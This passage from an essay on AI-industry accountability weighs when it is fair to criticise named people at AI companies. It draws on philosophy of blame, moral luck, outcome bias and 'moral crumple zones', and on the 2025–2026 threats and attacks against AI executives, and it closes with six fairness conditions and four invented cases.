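5. Naming her does enough good to justify the harm to her and to others.

A critic can be right that the claim was false and still be wrong about any of the rest.

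### Who may blame

Philosophers call the right to blame someone "standing". In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), G. A. Cohen observed that an accused person can deny the act, deny that it was wrong, or challenge the accuser's right to condemn it. The accuser may be a hypocrite who has done the same thing, or may be complicit because he helped to cause the wrong. Other philosophers add meddling, or blaming people for something that is none of the accuser's business.

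R. Jay Wallace argued in "Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons" (2010) that hypocrisy is wrong because people who blame others for what they excuse in themselves treat their own interest in avoiding blame as more important than other people's.

A critic's hypocrisy doesn't make the criticism false. A burglar who says burglary is wrong is right, even if another burglar owes him no apology. Someone without the same fault can repeat it and expect an answer, so a company that only attacks its critic's motives hasn't answered the criticism. Macalester Bell, in "The Standing to Blame" (2013), doubted that hypocrites lose standing at all, since their blame can still show people their faults.

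A rival's employee is the easiest critic to accuse of hypocrisy. Platformer reported that in April 2026 Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told her staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear". OpenAI's chief executive had been warning about extinction for a decade, so Anthropic could fairly ask why she objected to fear only in a competitor. If she had pointed out a false number in a system card, her job would have been a reason to check the claim but not to ignore it. Jacob Coxon had helped both of the companies he condemned, but he restored much of his standing as a critic by giving up his job and criticising both.

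An investor's right to criticise depends on the complaint. Shareholders misled by an executive have a stronger claim to an explanation than almost anyone. But an investor who read 93 pages of risk factors before buying the shares has little standing to call the company reckless. Owning a rival's shares mainly weakens a critic's credibility, and the critic should disclose it.

Readers can't tell whether an anonymous critic is a hypocrite, an accomplice or a competitor. They should give little weight to his opinion of somebody's character, but if he posts a document that anyone can verify, his identity hardly matters. It is somewhat unfair for an anonymous critic to name somebody else, because he exposes her to a risk that he avoids himself. An employee who would lose her job if she gave her name has a good excuse for this, but a competitor doesn't.

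It is rarely fair to accuse someone of meddling in a dispute about AI safety. If a system could endanger everyone, anyone may ask whether its maker told the truth about it. That does not entitle them to ask about private matters, such as an engineer's marriage.

### Luck and hindsight

People generally accept that nobody deserves blame for what they couldn't control. Thomas Nagel showed in "Moral Luck" (1979) how hard it is to apply this consistently. Suppose two drivers neglect their brakes, and a child runs in front of one of them. Most people blame that driver far more, although the child's appearance was the only difference. Similarly, two chief executives might release models with the same untested safeguard. If criminals happen to exploit only one of the models, reporters will name only the executive who released it.

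If two executives make the same decision and it leads to an accident for only one of them, a consistent critic would blame both equally for the decision. The unlucky executive must also compensate the victims and explain the accident, but these extra duties do not mean she deserves more blame.

Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement of the decision. For "Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation" (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds the doctor faced and what happened to the patient. The students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient did well. Outcomes affected the ratings even though the students who were asked about this said they shouldn't. Critics can partly correct for this by writing down what an executive knew on the day of the decision and asking whether they would have objected then.

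Luck also affects whose faults become public. Outsiders have read Greg Brockman's private notes because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Executives at companies that nobody has sued may have written worse things.

### The person nearest the machine

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that people who work with an automated system can take the blame for what it did, even though they had little control over it, and so protect the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had seldom practised. Yet many accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes.

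In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving and reduced its test crews from two people to one.

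AI companies could easily create such jobs. Suppose an employee must approve 200 automated test results in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. When one turns out to be wrong, the company can truthfully say that a human checked it, and its records will show her name. A critic should find out whether she had the time, information and authority to reject a result. If she did not, the critic should question whoever set the quota.

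### Whether naming punishes candour

After Evan Hubinger wrote that there was no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, critics quoted him against his employer. Colleagues who agreed but wrote nothing attracted no attention. If every frank statement becomes a headline naming its author, companies will let fewer people give interviews, staff will learn to keep quiet, and outsiders will lose some of their best evidence.

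Quoting candid staff against their employers also makes candid companies look worse. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom have grave doubts. If 20% of the doubters speak publicly at one company and 2% at the other, critics will find 60 worried researchers at the first and 6 at the second, and may conclude that the first is ten times as dangerous. In Amy Edmondson's study of hospitals, well-led units looked bad because their staff were more willing to report errors.

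The counterargument is that anonymity also protects the people who make the decisions. When OpenAI explained the warnings it had missed before the Hugging Face breach, it mentioned only unnamed leaders, so reporters could not ask them what they had understood. Executives who say they are protecting junior staff may mostly be protecting themselves.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different people. A critic can quote Hubinger as a witness to the missing plan while directing the complaint at the company. The charge that he shouldn't work at Anthropic at all is separate, and it applies equally to colleagues who know as much but stay silent. The candour argument doesn't protect an executive who approved a false claim, because she wasn't being candid.

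### To whom a person should answer

Some people would rather answer to a few well-informed judges than to the public. Oliver Habryka defended this preference in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality* (2019). He thought that power often gives people incentives that distort their beliefs, and that they should therefore choose carefully whom they answer to.

Habryka saw a trade-off in the size of the audience a person answers to. If it is very large, she can act only on simple principles that nearly everybody shares. He thought organisations that try to answer to "the public" tend to become secretive. Somebody misunderstands a statement, so the organisation says less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only the public relations department speaks. But if the audience is too small or too like-minded, nobody notices when the person's conduct departs from her stated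 beliefs. He recommended that a small group she trusts, such as auditors or a board, examine her closely, preferably in a way that outsiders can observe.

One objection is that this lets the accused choose her own judges. A chief executive could pick friends, or people who depend on her for money or access, and the people her technology endangers would have no say. Habryka's warning about like-minded audiences partly answers the objection, but he was mainly asking how a person can keep herself honest rather than who is entitled to an answer. A researcher with a private doubt may do well to take it to a few trusted colleagues, but an executive who imposes risks on strangers should also answer to people she didn't choose.

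A forum can be small without being hand-picked. For example, the British parliamentary committee that asked to read METR's unredacted report in confidence is small enough to follow the details, and Anthropic did not appoint it.

Holden Karnofsky and Habryka both worried that people who suffer for changing their minds will stop doing so. Critics should remember this before presenting someone's old statement as proof of bad faith.

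### Threats and attacks

Naming people in the AI industry can now put them in physical danger. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alert about an activist who had been part of the protest group Stop AI but had declared that he no longer belonged to it. According to Wired, as quoted in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he had allegedly expressed interest in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees".

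The most serious attack came on 10 April 2026. Federal prosecutors allege in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that a 20-year-old travelled to San Francisco to kill OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, and then attacked the company's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Police found a document that advocated killing AI executives and investors and listed names and purported addresses. State prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder, and Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that he pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

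Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* cited a local report that someone appeared to have targeted Altman's home again that weekend, but OpenAI told Platformer that a shooting near his property was unrelated.

Anthropic's staff have received threats too. On 15 April a man carrying an envelope with a top executive's name on it followed an employee into the company's lobby. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. There was no violence or arrest. Ellis and colleagues also described a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened to skin employees' children.

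People soon argued about who had encouraged the attack on Altman. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Other users of X responded that AI executives had often predicted disaster themselves (*Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, 2026). Altman at first connected the attack with an "incendiary" New Yorker profile of him, then withdrew the word.

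The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and all harassment. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it said that the suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role in the group or attended its events. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Mowshowitz condemned even the implication of violence and called violence immoral and ineffective.

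Krishnan's charge is too broad, because it would apply to Altman as well. Casey Newton made a similar point in Platformer, while insisting that Altman did not deserve to be attacked. Anyone who warns a large audience about a large danger may reach a few people who would respond violently. If one reader in ten million would, an article with 50 million readers reaches about five of them. That risk is a good reason to leave out addresses and daily routines, which mainly help an attacker, and to avoid suggesting that getting rid of one person would end the danger. It can't be a reason never to give such warnings, since some of them are true.

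Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but said preventing radicalisation had to be "an active, ongoing effort". This sensible middle position is close to Iris Marion Young's idea that people can share a duty to change something without being guilty of it.

### Criticism, protest and harassment

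Critics give reasons, which the person they criticise can answer. Protesters add pressure through numbers or disruption, and sometimes break the law. Harassment works by frightening or exhausting a person.

People who went on hunger strike over AI were protesting, and so were the Stop AI members who blocked OpenAI's doors, even though police arrested some of them. In November 2025, an investigator for the public defender walked on stage during a talk to serve Altman with a subpoena to testify at the blockaders' trial. This must have embarrassed him, but nobody was trying to frighten him, and a court can excuse a witness or limit the questions. Masked people who objected to a computing facility had gone further by visiting the home of a utility board member in Ypsilanti, Michigan, where one of them allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn, according to Feiner. The visit was threatening even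 before anyone broke anything, because they covered their faces and went to a home rather than an office.

Criticism can become harassment when many people send it at once, even if each of them is polite. One email asking a researcher to defend a claim is criticism, but 5,000 in a day would make it impossible for her to work. A critic with a large following should expect this when he names someone who has none.

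### Six conditions and four invented cases

Six conditions would rule out most unfair criticism of named people. The person should have a public role in the claim, either because she made it publicly or because her position makes her responsible for it. She should have had real control over the claim, and the critic should have evidence of what she did herself, not just of what her employer did. He should state the standard she failed to meet, as Richard Ngo asked critics to do, and give her a chance to reply before he publishes. The criticism should be in proportion to what she did and to the harm that naming her may cause.

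| | Public role | Real control | Evidence of her or his part | Fair to name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive who misstates a test result | Yes | Yes | A recording and the system card | Yes |
| Junior author of a misleading system card | No | Very little | Her name in a list of 60 | No |
| Safety lead who stays silent | Yes, as a regular speaker | Could object, but not stop the release | He knew, but may have objected in private | Ask him first |
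| Researcher whose forecast failed | Yes, for the forecast | Yes | The published forecast | Yes, for the forecast only |

Suppose a famous chief executive tells a conference that her company's model passed all 400 of its safety tests, but the system card the company published that morning lists 12 failures. A reporter can fairly name her, quote both figures and ask for a correction, but shouldn't call her a liar without evidence that she knew about the failures. She is already so well known that one more critical article adds little to the danger she faces, though that danger may be considerable.

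A junior author might help format the results section of a system card that leaves out a known weakness. Naming her would not tell readers who decided to leave it out, and could bring thousands of strangers to her social media accounts. A critic should name the company and whoever approved the card. Naming her might become fair if documents showed that she had invented a result, because she would then have had control over what was reported. Even then, the critic should first give her and the company a chance to correct the record.

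The safety lead knew about the same weakness two weeks before the release and said nothing in public. He may have fought to delay the release and lost, or he may never have mentioned the weakness to anyone. He would be far more complicit in the second case, but outsiders can't tell which happened. A critic should ask him, and should recognise that a confidentiality agreement may prevent a full answer. But if the safety lead then goes on a podcast and says the system card is complete, he has made a false claim of his own, and it is fair to criticise him by name for it.

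The researcher gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a major power cut by the end of 2026, and no such power cut happened. A critic may name her because she published the forecast under her own name, but he should report the 70%, since good forecasters get about three such predictions in ten wrong. Her record over many forecasts would be better evidence. If she had made 20 independent forecasts at 70% and only 8 had come true, she would probably have been overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 200 times. That record would not show that she was dishonest. If she has since lowered her estimates, the critic should mention that too.

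These conditions could reward secrecy, because a company that keeps poor records leaves critics without evidence against any individual. To limit this, critics should need less evidence to question a named person than to accuse one. A critic can fairly ask an executive by name who approved a false claim, based on her position alone, and can fairly report it if she refuses to answer.
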